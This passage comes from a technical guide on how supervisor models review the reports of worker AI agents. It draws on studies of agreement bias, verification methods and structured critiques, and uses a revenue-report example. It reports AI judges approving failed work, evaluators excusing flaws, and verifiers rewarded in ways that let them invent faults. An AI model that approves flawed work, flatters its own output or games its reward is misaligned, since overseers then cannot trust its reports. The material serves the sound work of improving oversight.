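Yan also describes a setup at Cognition in which a cheaper model could consult a stronger one during a task. If the cheaper model had never opened an important file, the stronger one often made up theories when it should have asked for the file. Cognition found it better to pass along the cheaper model's entire context for these consultations. Manager agents similarly tended to give overly detailed instructions even when they lacked detailed information about the code.

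None of this evidence tests a supervisor in quite its usual position. A supervisor normally never has the worker's conversation in its context, but it does have its own, which contains its plan and perhaps its guess about the season. A fresh session would also remove these, though no one seems to have tested whether a supervisor judges reports better in a fresh session than in the one where it planned the task.

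### Hiding the conclusion

Hiding the worker's conclusion from the supervisor should reduce false acceptances, because the supervisor has nothing to agree with. It should also reduce trivial findings about the report, because the supervisor has no finished text to edit. But the supervisor then has to work out an answer itself, which takes more effort, and it may make the same mistake as the worker. It also needs the raw evidence, since a summary without its conclusion would leave it almost nothing to judge.

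Ghafouri's judges and Song's reviewers always saw the finished work, so we can learn little about this cut from their results. RI-Bench comes closer, because some of its conference chairs read a paper without any reviews. Three generic reviews led some chairs away from the conference's real decision, but three specific reviews supporting that decision raised the chairs' agreement with it from 69% to 99%.

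If we treat the conference's decisions as correct, hiding the reviews would have kept bad advice from the chairs, but also a lot of good advice. So it makes sense to hide the worker's conclusion only at first, while the supervisor writes down what it expects to find.

### What to pass up in the shop

For the revenue report, the evidence suggests passing up these things at the start:

- **The task**, including the decision that depends on it. If the supervisor knows that the owner wants to find out whether something is broken, it has a reason to care more about missing orders than about an axis label.
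- **The data**, or an excerpt that the worker didn't choose. Order counts by region for this week, last week and the same week last year would take up only a few lines.
- **The query**, exactly as the worker ran it, together with its output.
- **The changed files**, shown as the differences between this week's query and last week's. The new filter might be a single line.

At first, the developer should withhold from the supervisor the word "seasonal", the statement that all checks passed, the worker's reasoning and the chart. If the supervisor guessed at a seasonal cause when it assigned the task, the developer should start the review in a fresh context without that guess.

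The supervisor must also be able to open the full table of orders, the query's history, the code for the checks and the worker's log. Above all, it must be able to run its own query without the worker's filter.

When the supervisor does receive the report, it should get any limitations in the worker's own words, because summaries can lose them, as the committee reports in RI-Bench often did. It may also need facts from the worker's conversation. For example, if the owner had stopped selling to the region and asked the worker to leave out its orders, a supervisor in a fresh context would report the filter as a serious fault. The task given to the supervisor should therefore include the owner's request.

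No experiment has tested this whole arrangement, or compared all three cuts on the same reports while counting both false acceptances and trivial findings. A developer can partly fill this gap by running the supervisor on the same test reports, adding or removing one item at a time. The worker's reasoning is a good item to start with, since it made some judges stricter and others more lenient.

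## Having the supervisor judge before it reads the worker's answer

The supervisor in the shop may have known that a good report would rule out missing data, but it didn't hold the worker's report to that standard. A developer can try to fix this by having the supervisor write down the standard before it reads the report, then compare the two.

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, gave agreement bias its name and tested this remedy for it.

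### How often models approve failed work

Their judges read the records of about 1,300 runs by two agents that operate a computer. One agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, worked in VisualWebArena, a set of imitation websites where a typical task is to buy the cheapest product of some kind. The other, UI-TARS-1.5, used ordinary desktop programs in a test called OSWorld. Scripts that could inspect the websites and programs directly scored the first agent as successful on 47% of its tasks and the second on 22%.

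Each judge saw the task, the screenshots and the agent's actions, which is far more than most supervisors see. The judges still approved 22% to 66% of the failed runs, depending on the model. In one of these runs, the agent searched for the product, clicked on the first result and put it in the cart. It never compared prices or checked out. The judge approved the run and gave reasons for calling it correct.

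GPT and Qwen models also approved failed runs by the Gemini agent, so self-preference can't fully explain the approvals. The judges saw the agent's actions but not its written reasoning, so persuasive writing can't fully explain them either. Hiding the worker's reasoning from the supervisor may therefore not prevent agreement bias.

### Two steps instead of one

Andrade and colleagues call their remedy self-grounded verification. In the first step, the model describes how people typically carry out a task like this one. In the second, it reads the record and judges it with that description in view. As formulas, the model first draws a description k and then a verdict v:

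k ~ P(text | q, s, C)

v ~ P(text | q, τ, C, k)

Here q is the task, C is the instructions, and s is the small amount of information the model needs to understand the task, such as a screenshot of the starting page. τ (tau) is the full record of the run. P is the probability the model assigns to a text when its context contains everything to the right of the bar. An ordinary judge takes only the second step, without k.

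The record τ doesn't appear in the first formula, so the model can't adjust its description to fit what the agent did. When Andrade and colleagues showed the models the record and asked for the description and the verdict in one reply, the models tended to fit the description to the record and judged less well. Broad descriptions also worked better than narrow ones.

The table shows six of the 14 model settings they tested, with the results before and after they added the first step.

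| Judge | Failed runs approved | Successful runs rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66% → 49% | 4% → 10% | 55% → 65% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% → 35% | 4% → 8% | 60% → 74% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% → 46% | 8% → 11% | 60% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% → 24% | 6% → 12% | 68% → 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% → 22% | 10% → 13% | 74% → 81% |
| GPT-5 | 22% → 13% | 14% → 15% | 81% → 86% |

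GPT-4.1 mini improved the most. It caught 25 percentage points more of the failed runs, and its accuracy rose by 14 points. But in 13 of the 14 settings, the judge also rejected more successful runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected twice as many.

Calculated from these figures, d′ rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from about 1.9 to 2.2 for GPT-5, so these two judges became somewhat better at telling failed runs from successful ones. Gemini 2.5 Lite stays at about 1.3, so it only became stricter. For most of the models, the first step seems to make them both stricter and better at telling the runs apart, and the change in strictness accounts for much of the drop in false acceptances.

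Some of the extra rejections are debatable. The scripts count a run as successful if the agent buys the first search result and it happens to be the cheapest. A judge that has just written "compare the prices" rejects the run, because nothing in it shows that the product was the cheapest. A report with an unsupported conclusion is flawed even if the conclusion is true, so a supervisor might be right to send it back.

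### Remedies that did not work

Andrade and colleagues tried several cheaper remedies on VisualWebArena, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. When the judge reasoned step by step before its verdict, it caught 47% of the failed runs. Other changes to the procedure had these effects:

- Taking the most common of eight verdicts raised this to 48%. When the researchers drew many verdicts on failed runs, only 48% were right, so a vote often confirms the mistake.
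- Removing the middle rating, "partial success", lowered it to 36%.
- Detailed criteria that other researchers had written for web tasks raised it to 53%, but the judge then rejected 17% of the successful runs, up from 10%.
- Turning on the model's extended reasoning raised it to 55%.

Self-grounded verification caught 71% of the failed runs and rejected 16% of the successful ones, beating the handwritten criteria on both measures. The researchers tried 28 versions of the rating scale, with different wording and order, and the ratings still bunched near the top.

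### Sending the agent back to work

Andrade and colleagues let the agent act on the judge's verdict. When the VisualWebArena agent declared a task finished, the judge read the record and, if it found the task incomplete, sent the agent back with feedback. The agent completed 45% of its tasks alone, 46% with an ordinary judge and 54% with a judge that had first described the task. On OSWorld, where the judge intervened every five steps, the figures were 22%, 24% and 27%.

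False rejections did little damage in this arrangement. On VisualWebArena, the judge wrongly objected to finished work on 7.4% of tasks, but the agent usually rechecked its work and reached a correct result again. Only 0.8% of tasks went from success to failure. If the supervisor's rejection had been final, the full 7.4% would have failed.

### Solving the task first

In self-grounded verification, the supervisor describes how to do the task but doesn't do it. It could also work out its own answer before it opens the report, which would give it a more definite expectation. For example, its own count of orders could contradict the claim that "the fall is seasonal", which a list of sensible steps can't do.

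Andrade and colleagues came closest to this with a simulated robot arm that had to fit a hook into a base and then hang a tool on it. The judge first predicted what the scene should look like at a given moment, then compared its prediction with the camera image and had the robot replan if they didn't match. The robot finished 16 of 50 attempts, compared with 12 when it had no judge and 8 when the judge made no prediction. These differences are small enough that chance could explain them, and predicting a scene is much easier than solving a task.

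A supervisor that solves every task itself loses most of the benefit of delegating. When its answer differs from the worker's, the disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, then on tasks where only one is right, it is the worker half the time. A supervisor that overruled the worker at every disagreement would therefore introduce as many errors as it corrected. It should treat a disagreement as a reason to look at the evidence. Agreement makes an answer more likely to be right, but less so if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

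### Recording claims before a challenge

In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) tested another kind of advance commitment, this time in agents whose work a user challenges. Before reading the user's message, the agent writes a private "Claim Checklist". For each claim about its work, it records its confidence from 0 to 1 and either its evidence, such as a passing test, or a note that it hasn't checked. It also lists the options it has rejected.

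The agent then reads the message and identifies which claims it concerns. If its confidence in a claim was at least 0.5, it keeps that part of the work and asks the user which case fails, or tests the fault if the user has named one. If its confidence was lower, it fixes the fault the user names, or asks a question if the complaint is too vague to locate the fault.

In one experiment, five Gemini models judged whether a piece of code met each of its requirements and then received a complaint that named no fault. Without a checklist, they reversed 12.2% of their correct judgments that the code met a requirement (744 of 6,074). Their confidence fell about equally whether or not the code met the requirement, so they had not used the complaint to find errors. With a checklist and rules for using it, they reversed 1 of 6,130 such judgments.

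Bui also tested whether the order matters. Each of the same five models received 15 correct reports or calculations paired with a mistaken complaint, and 5 flawed ones paired with a valid correction.

| | Correct drafts spoiled (of 75) | Flawed drafts fixed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 41 | 24 |
| Checklist written after reading the complaint | 34 | 24 |
| Checklist written before, without confidence figures | 32 | 23 |
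| Full checklist written before | 9 | 23 |

A checklist that the agent wrote after reading the complaint was hardly better than no checklist. Andrade and colleagues saw the same pattern when the model gave its description and verdict in one reply. In both cases, the model's supposedly independent view drifted towards the material it was meant to judge.

But a simple instruction gives much of the same benefit. In a separate run of this test with the four smaller models, the agents spoiled 35 of 60 correct drafts without help, 4 when told to stand firm unless the complaint contained new evidence, and none with the full checklist. On exam questions where half of the user's hints were right and half were wrong, the average share of hints the agents handled correctly was only 0.2 to 3.0 percentage points higher with the checklist than with the instruction alone.

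The checklist could also do harm. When complaints and valid bug reports arrived while the four smaller models were still writing code, the models finished 35 of 80 tasks without a checklist and 22 with one. With the checklist, they had committed themselves to code that wasn't ready. They finished 29 with a version that skipped the checklist when the agent was already confident. All the users were simulated, and Bui tested only Gemini models.

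Bui's agents were defending their own work, so they resemble a worker facing a supervisor's objection more than a supervisor reading a report. The method's most direct use is to stop a worker from abandoning a sound conclusion just because the supervisor objected. A supervisor faces a similar challenge when a report contradicts what it expected or when a worker replies to its objections. A record would plausibly help there too, but this is an inference from a different situation.

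### Which model should review which

The supervisor's expectation is limited by how well it understands the task, so the choice of model matters. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, couldn't run code, and had to submit a final program, which could be the draft unchanged.

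| Writer and reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Fixed | Broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, reviewed by Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| Codex, reviewed by Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| Claude, reviewed by Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude, reviewed by Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | −10 |

Codex improved its own drafts but made Claude's worse, partly because fewer of Claude's needed fixing. Only 10 of Claude's drafts failed, while 106 worked and could be broken. Codex had fixed 64% of its own failing drafts and broken 7% of its working ones. At those rates, it would have fixed about 6 of Claude's drafts and broken about 8. A reviewer that improves a weak writer's drafts may therefore not improve a strong writer's, even if it reviews both equally well.

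But Codex did worse than that. Xiang and colleagues read some of the cases and report that Codex tended to throw out a working design and start again, while Claude tended to repair one fault and keep the rest. In one case, Codex replaced a correct method for finding medians with one that failed. The researchers didn't count how often this happened. They suggest that the reviewer should first decide whether to intervene at all, a step missing from their prompt.

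At least one of the fixes had nothing to do with programming, since Claude only removed stray formatting that had stopped the scoring program from reading the code. Each mixed pairing differs significantly from its writer working alone, but the two pairings don't differ significantly from each other (p = 0.14 after correction for multiple tests). Claude alone solved 91.4% of the problems at $0.23 each, while Codex with Claude as its reviewer solved 89.7% at $0.44 each, so a developer with access to both models would have done better to use Claude alone on these problems.

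### A manager that plans before it reviews

The reviewers in that study read the draft before forming a view of their own. Liu (2026), in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, tested a supervisor that decides on a fix before the worker writes any code. The supervisor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read a bug report from a real software project but couldn't open the code. It had a cheaper worker, GPT-5-mini, look up two or three things, and used the answers to write a plan that gave the cause of the bug, the changes to make and what to leave alone. The worker made the changes, and the supervisor compared them with the plan and either approved them or sent them back.

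This pair fixed 62% of 200 bugs, compared with 51% for the worker alone and 60% for Sonnet alone. Liu estimates that the pair used about a fifth as many Sonnet tokens as Sonnet alone, but more than twice as many tokens in total.

When the manager only reviewed finished work, without first sending the worker to explore or writing a plan, the pair fixed 53%. Liu concludes that the manager's value lies in directing the work. But the plan both guided the worker and gave the manager a standard for judging the result, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

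GPT-5-mini gained nothing from managing a copy of itself. On a subset of 50 bugs, it fixed 42% this way and 44% alone, a difference of one bug. Liu describes this difference as harm, but it could easily be due to chance. As a manager, GPT-5-mini wrote plausible plans that named files that didn't exist or missed the cause of the bug, and the worker followed them anyway. The study tested only one strong model and one weak one, so we can't tell from it how much stronger than the worker a manager has to be.

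In an early trial on five bugs, the manager did worse when it could open the code. It would read a file and declare that someone had already fixed the bug. This seems to conflict with Ghafouri's finding that judges need the evidence. Five bugs are too few to be sure, but the two results would be consistent if a supervisor does best when it decides what to look for before it opens the files.

### Finding the missing region

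Before the supervisor in the shop reads the report, the developer gives it only the task: revenue is down 8% this week, and the owner wants to know whether something is broken. The supervisor might then write:

- A good investigation first checks that the data are complete. The shop sells in five regions, so all five should appear.
- If the fall is seasonal, most regions should be down by a similar amount, and the same week last year should show a dip.
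- If something is broken, the fall is more likely to be concentrated in one place.
- My first guess is the season. Confidence 0.4, not checked.

The supervisor then opens the worker's record and finds a chart and a query for total revenue. The worker has not split the sales by region, so the supervisor asks for that. The last column of this table shows the result. The figures are invented and in thousands of dollars.

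| Region | Last week | This week if the fall were seasonal | This week according to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 30.0 | 27.6 | 30.0 |
| South | 27.0 | 24.8 | 27.0 |
| East | 20.0 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| West | 15.0 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| Coast | 8.0 | 7.4 | (no row) |
| Total | 100.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 |

The seasonal explanation looked reasonable because the two totals for this week are the same. The difference is in the regional figures, where four regions are unchanged and the fifth is missing.

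The supervisor could still miss this if it hadn't written anything down. A query that groups sales by region normally returns no row for a region without matching orders, so the worker's table would list four regions with normal sales and leave out the fifth instead of showing it as zero. A supervisor that had written "five regions" would have a reason to count the regions in the table. It could then run its own query without the filter, find $8,000 of orders from the Coast, and compare this week's query with last week's.

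The supervisor's notes contain nothing about the chart, so the supervisor has less reason to start with the axis label. This benefit is a guess, because Andrade and colleagues counted incorrect verdicts but not trivial findings.

### When the expectation doesn't help

Sometimes the supervisor can't form a useful expectation. The tasks in VisualWebArena were mostly ordinary shopping and browsing, which models know a lot about. For an unusual task, a model may write only that the worker should be thorough and check its sources, and almost any report satisfies that. In the shop, the supervisor needs to know that there are five regions, and it can't work that out from general knowledge of retail.

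Even a detailed plan can leave out something necessary. One of Liu's bugs needed an extra parameter, which the manager hadn't planned for because none of the worker's answers had mentioned it. The worker discovered the need for it while writing the code and added it, and the fix succeeded. A supervisor that treated its plan as the only right answer would have rejected that fix. The supervisor should therefore ask why a report departs from its expectation before it objects.

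An expectation can also be wrong. In one VisualWebArena task, the user would have accepted an item from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, and the agent had found one. The judge insisted on the cheapest item across both states, and the agent ran out of steps trying to compare them. The ecology reviewer that thought explaining 36% of the variation was poor would probably have set its mistaken standard in advance too.

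Writing down a wrong expectation may make it harder to give up. Bui tested this with financial questions where the four smaller models often started with a wrong answer and more than 70% of the user's replies contained a helpful correction. After the reply, these models passed 66% to 74% of the tasks without a checklist but only 20% to 52% with one. Gemini 4.0 Argon, whose first answers were much better, passed 86% without a checklist and 84% with one. A supervisor that knows little about the task should mark its expectations as guesses and give them up when the worker produces evidence against them.

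The record can also pick up errors from the conversation. One of Bui's agents had finished its work and passed its tests when it received a baseless complaint. It kept the work, but its next checklist cited the complaint as evidence that the work needed revision. After another complaint, it rewrote the code, which then failed five of the six goals it had met before. A supervisor that updates its notes between rounds could similarly treat the worker's claim that all checks passed as evidence that they did, so it should record who made a claim separately from what anyone has verified.

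Finally, the supervisor may make the worker's mistake when it forms its own expectation. In another VisualWebArena task, both the agent and the judge miscounted the objects in a picture, so the judge approved the wrong answer. The same could happen in the shop if the supervisor took its list of regions from this week's filtered query. It would expect four regions, find four and approve the report. The supervisor should take the list from somewhere the filter can't have affected, such as last month's accounts.

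## Giving the critique a structure

A supervisor that has written down "five regions" has a standard for judging the report, but nothing yet stops it from returning a dozen objections with the missing region in eighth place. A structured critique is a review in a set form, and a developer can build one in five steps:

1. Agree the criteria before the worker starts.
2. Set a threshold for each criterion, below which the report fails.
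3. Require evidence and a consequence for every finding.
4. Grade the severity of each finding.
5. Have a second pass remove findings that are false or trivial.

Agreed criteria and thresholds mainly prevent false acceptance, because they make it harder for a supervisor to notice a fault and approve the report anyway. The remaining steps mainly prevent false rejections and trivial findings. A developer who only adds criteria may make the supervisor stricter but no more accurate, as happened with Jin and Chen's longer prompts.

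### An evaluator that talked itself into approving

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that builds complete web applications from a prompt of one to four sentences. Agents that judged their own work tended to praise it confidently even when it was plainly mediocre, so the system splits the job among three agents. A planner expands the prompt into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator judges the result. The first version ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

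Splitting the job wasn't enough. In early runs the evaluator found real problems, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially, so subtler bugs got through. Showing it more evidence would have helped with the superficial testing but not with the approvals, because it had already found those problems and misjudged how serious they were.

One remedy was a contract between the generator and the evaluator. The generator worked in sprints, each adding one feature. Before writing code for a sprint, it proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. The contract for the third sprint, for the level editor of a video game maker, had 27 criteria.

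The evaluator also graded each sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, with a hard threshold for each. If any grade fell below its threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received detailed feedback. An average would let good grades make up for a bad one. Grades of 9, 9, 9 and 3 average 7.5, which could seem like a passing grade even if the 3 is for functionality.

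To assign these grades, it tested the running application through Playwright, a tool that lets a program click and type on a web page. The evaluator checked the interface, the server and the contents of the database.

A threshold can't stop an evaluator from giving a 7 where it should give a 3, so its grades need correcting too. In earlier experiments with web-page design, Rajasekaran gave the evaluator example pages with detailed breakdowns of their scores. This brought its judgment closer to the developer's and reduced the drift in scores from one round to the next. For the application builder, Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote the prompt to prevent them. The grading seemed reasonable after several rounds of this.

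### What the system achieved and what it missed

Anthropic compared the full system with a single agent on one prompt asking for a tool to make retro video games. According to a summary by Nextpoint, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, and the full system took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's editor looked plausible, but its games didn't respond to the player's input, and nothing on the screen showed why. The full system produced a game that Rajasekaran could play.

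The evaluator still missed some faults. The character overlapped with a platform after landing on it, and a wall too high to jump over blocked the way through a level. There were also small layout problems, awkward interactions, and bugs in deeply nested features that the evaluator hadn't tested thoroughly.

With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and had the evaluator review the application only after the generator finished building it. The evaluator became unnecessary overhead on tasks the new model could do reliably alone, but it still helped with the harder parts. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything. Developers should recheck whether a supervisor is worth its cost whenever they change the worker's model.

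This is a developer's account without a controlled comparison. The full system had a planner, a much longer specification, separate sprints and more than 20 times the budget, so we can't credit its better game to the evaluator alone. Anthropic doesn't report false acceptance rates before and after the changes, or how many of the evaluator's objections were trivial. Rajasekaran also tried cutting the system back radically, but the result was worse and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered.

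The generator could also read the criteria, which affected its work directly. Even before any feedback, its first designs were noticeably better than designs made without the criteria. But a phrase about "museum quality" made the designs look more alike. In the shop, a worker told to show sales by region will probably find the missing region itself. It may also do only what the criteria mention, so a supervisor has some reason not to share a few of its checks.

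### Checks written with the plan

Some criteria can be written as code. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriMAP, a system whose planner writes the checks for each subtask along with the subtask. The planner writes a check in Python if code can test the requirement, or an instruction for a verifying model if the requirement calls for judgment, such as whether a summary covers the main claim.

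A worker then does the subtask, and its result fails if any check fails. The worker sees which check failed and why, and can try up to three times. If it still fails, the planner uses the record of the attempts to write a new plan.

One of the test problems shows what these checks can do. It asks whether there is a value of x that never solves this equation, whatever the value of a:

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

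The worker solved the equation for a and looked for values of x that make the formula's denominator zero. It found −2 and 2 and offered both as answers. A generic verifier confirmed that both make the denominator zero and passed the result. But −2 also makes the numerator zero, and if we put it into the original equation, every term cancels and the equation holds for all values of a. VeriMAP's check made that substitution and rejected −2. The worker tried again and correctly answered 2.

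The generic verifier repeated the worker's reasoning, while the planned check went back to the original equation. Similarly, a supervisor in the shop could either rerun the worker's query and confirm the 8% fall, or go back to the unfiltered orders.

Xu and colleagues compared the planned checks with a generic verifier that judged work only against the subtask's instructions. GPT-4.1 was the planner and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini did the work. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of cases in which the verifier passed wrong work, followed by the percentage in which it failed correct work. Both appear to be percentages of all tasks.

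| Task | Generic verifier | Planned checks |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 18.8 / 14.2 | 21.2 / 4.8 |
| Short programs | 13.5 / 0.7 | 2.1 / 18.6 |
| Hard programs | 71.6 / 0.0 | 23.0 / 21.6 |
| School mathematics | 12.8 / 1.8 | 6.4 / 0.4 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 65.4 / 1.4 | 55.4 / 1.0 |

On the hard programs, the generic verifier seems to have passed everything, since the system solved 28.4% of the tasks and the verifier wrongly passed the other 71.6%. The planned checks caught many of these failures but also rejected a lot of correct programs. In mathematics they reduced both kinds of error, though they still passed wrong answers on more than half of the olympiad problems.

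The rule that one failed check fails the whole result may explain some of the false rejections. If each of n checks wrongly fails correct work with probability p, and the checks err independently, then correct work passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. VeriMAP ran an average of about 14 Python checks on each hard program. If each check wrongly failed correct work 2% of the time, correct work would pass all 14 about 75% of the time (0.98¹⁴), and would pass 27 such checks 58% of the time. Each criterion in a long mandatory list therefore has to be very reliable, and a developer should make a criterion mandatory only if failing it would change the decision.

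VeriMAP solved 40.5% of the hard programming tasks and 41.2% of the olympiad problems, compared with 28.4% and 29.0% for the system with the generic verifier. But GPT-4.1 working alone solved 36.5% and 40.8%, so most of the gain came from making up for a weak worker. When o3 or Claude Sonnet 4 did the planning, the planner's checks did worse than the generic verifier on the document questions, where most of the checks were written in natural language. The planner also writes both the task and the test, so anything it forgets will probably be missing from both.

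### Evidence for each finding

Requiring a reviewer to quote the passage behind each objection doesn't prevent it from inventing faults, because a quotation only proves that the passage exists. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. CriticGPT attached every comment to a quoted passage of the program. It caught more of the bugs that people had planted than paid human reviewers did, but it also raised many more trivial points and imaginary bugs.

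Better evidence would come out differently if the finding were false. For a program, that could be an input that produces the wrong result. Many of the false objections in Jin and Chen's study lacked one. For the revenue report, it could be the output of a query. An evidence gate requires such evidence, so an objection has no effect until a program has checked its proof.

The supervisor should also have to state, for each finding, what the reader would decide differently if it were true. For the chart's axis label, the answer is "nothing". No one seems to have measured how much this requirement reduces trivial findings, but it at least makes the supervisor consider whether each finding matters before it returns a report.

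### More faults found, more faults invented

CriticGPT also showed why a reviewer needs some limit on what it reports. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real bug, and the more likely it was to include a trivial or invented one. McAleese and colleagues turned this into a setting. For each program they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

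quality score + length setting × number of quoted passages.

The quality score came from a second model that had learned to predict people's ratings. A higher length setting favoured longer critiques, and the settings the researchers tried produced two to five comments on average. Longer critiques missed fewer serious problems but contained more spurious claims. The researchers did not know which balance between the two was best.

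Having people review CriticGPT's findings improved on this trade-off and was more useful than changing the length setting alone. When reviewers edited CriticGPT's critique, they often deleted comments. Their final critiques covered the serious problems about as well as CriticGPT's own, with fewer trivial and invented ones.

The trade-off may be weaker in models newer than CriticGPT. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's criticisms of scientific papers were about as good when they raised its limit from five criticisms to fifteen. But they tested one model on one automatic test, so it is worth trying different limits on one's own supervisor.

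### A filter for false and trivial comments

The second look can be a model's job too. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, describe a system for reviewing changes to the software behind a short-video service with nearly 400 million daily users. A reviewing model has to answer three questions about each of its own comments:

- Is it a nitpick?
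- Is the problem false?
- How serious is the problem?

It answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 means a nitpick, a false problem or a negligible one, and 7 means a real and severe problem. The system discards any comment that scores 4 or less on either of the first two questions, sorts the rest by severity and usually keeps the top five.

Three reviewers do this separately. A "meta-reviewer" merges their comments and drops any that only one reviewer made. A "validator" then looks at the code again, rescores the comments with the same three questions and removes those that score too low. A "translator" puts the remaining comments into the developers' language.

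Lu and colleagues tested the system on 45 past changes, each of which had introduced a fault that cost the company money. Filtering comments by the reviewers' own scores helped little. When a single Llama 3.1 405B reviewer discarded its low-scoring comments, the share of comments that missed the known fault fell only from 94% to 92%, while the share of faults it found fell from 37% to 33%. The validator had a much larger effect. The table gives results for the 45 changes, calculated from the published rates. "Large" is Llama 3.1 405B and "small" is the 70B version.

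| Reviewers and validator | Found the fault | Commented but missed the fault | Made no comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large reviewers, no validator | 14 | 30 | 1 |
| Large reviewers, large validator | 9 | 30 | 6 |
| Large reviewers, small validator | 1 | 17 | 27 |
| Small reviewers, no validator | 9 | 32 | 4 |
| Small reviewers, large validator | 8 | 21 | 16 |

With large models in both roles, the validator removed many irrelevant comments but also lost 5 of the 14 faults. The small validator lost nearly all of them. But when the large model checked the small reviewers' comments, the system found only one fault fewer than it did without a validator, and it left 12 more changes without any comment. If a developer can afford a strong model in only one role, these results favour using it as the validator. With 45 changes, though, a difference of one or two faults could easily be due to chance.

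Every code change in this test had a real fault, so whenever the system made no comment, that was a false acceptance. The test therefore can't show whether the filter also keeps the system quiet when the code is sound, which is what a developer would most want from it. Lu and colleagues also count every comment that isn't about the known fault as a false alarm, though some of these comments may have been true and useful.

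### Checking that the reported faults exist

A model can learn to invent faults in training if the training rewards only its verdicts. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found this problem when they trained a model to check mathematical proofs. The verifier describes any faults in a proof and scores it 0 if it is fundamentally flawed, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 1 if it is complete. Experts had already scored the training proofs. If the verifier's score is s′ and the experts' score is s, the reward is

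R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because its third step is wrong. A verifier that gives it 0 for an imaginary error in the fifth step still gets the full reward of 1. Training on this reward can therefore produce a verifier that rejects flawed proofs for errors they don't contain.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a "meta-verifier" on experts' ratings of the verifier's critiques. It checks whether each reported fault exists and whether the faults justify the score, and then rates the critique 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's new reward is a product:

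R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

R_format is 1 if the critique has the required form and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. The verifier that imagined an error in step five now gets a reward of 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. After this training, the average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. These ratings came from the meta-verifier, whose ratings were also used in the reward, so experts might have seen a smaller improvement.

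The meta-verifier checks only the faults that the verifier reports. If a critique finds no faults, the meta-verifier is instructed to treat that as reasonable, even when the proof has obvious errors. The penalty for missing a fault comes from R_score instead. A second pass over a supervisor's findings has the same limitation. It can remove an invented objection to the revenue report but can't flag the missing region.

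Shao and colleagues also used this check to label new proofs automatically. The verifier examined each proof several times, and the meta-verifier assessed each reported fault several times. A low score counted only if enough of the critiques that gave it were each confirmed by most of these assessments. A proof got full marks if no confirmed fault was found, and unclear cases were sent to experts or thrown out. A developer could use this procedure on a supervisor's most serious objections without training a model, but the extra runs cost money, and copies of one model may confirm each other's mistakes.

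### The review form for the revenue report

Before the worker in the shop starts, the supervisor tells it what the report must show. The supervisor fills in the last column after reading the report and the worker's log, but before running any queries of its own.

| Criterion | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The data are complete | All five regions in last month's accounts appear | Not shown |
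| The cause has been tested | The data fit this cause and count against at least one other | Fail |
| The figures are right | Every figure matches the query's output | Pass |
| The chart is clear | None, because the decision doesn't depend on it | One comment |

The supervisor has to give a result for every criterion, so it can't skip the regions just because the report never mentions them. It then lists its findings and grades each by severity on a three-level scale, based on what should happen to the report.

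| Rank | Finding | Evidence | Consequence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The seasonal claim is untested | The log has one query, for total revenue, and nothing by region or from last year | The owner may leave a fault in place | Blocks acceptance |
| 2 | "All checks passed" doesn't support the claim | The checks only test that the query runs and returns a figure for each day | The owner may trust the total too much | Correct before use |
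| 3 | The chart has the wrong axis label | The axis reads "orders", but the values match the revenue column | None for this decision | Note only |

The supervisor's draft had two more findings. One was that the chart left out Sunday, but the chart has seven points, so the second pass removed that finding. It also removed the other, a preference for a bar chart, as trivial. It could have removed the note about the axis label too, but a note does no harm as long as it can't cause another round of changes by itself.

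The second pass also needs a limit, since Lu and colleagues' validator removed real faults along with the trivial comments. The developer could require it to cite contrary evidence before it removes a finding that blocks acceptance. For the seasonal claim, that evidence would be a comparison with last year or a table of sales by region, and the worker's log contains neither.

The supervisor can also use the form to work out what to do next. Once it has the orders by region, it can rewrite its first finding to say that the data contradict the seasonal claim.

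## Deciding what happens after the supervisor objects

The review form for the revenue report contains a finding that blocks acceptance, but the developer still has to decide what an objection can do. There are four main choices:

- **Advise.** The report goes to the owner unchanged, with the objection attached.
- **Block.** Nobody acts on the report until someone settles the objection.
- **Send back.** The worker has to revise the report.
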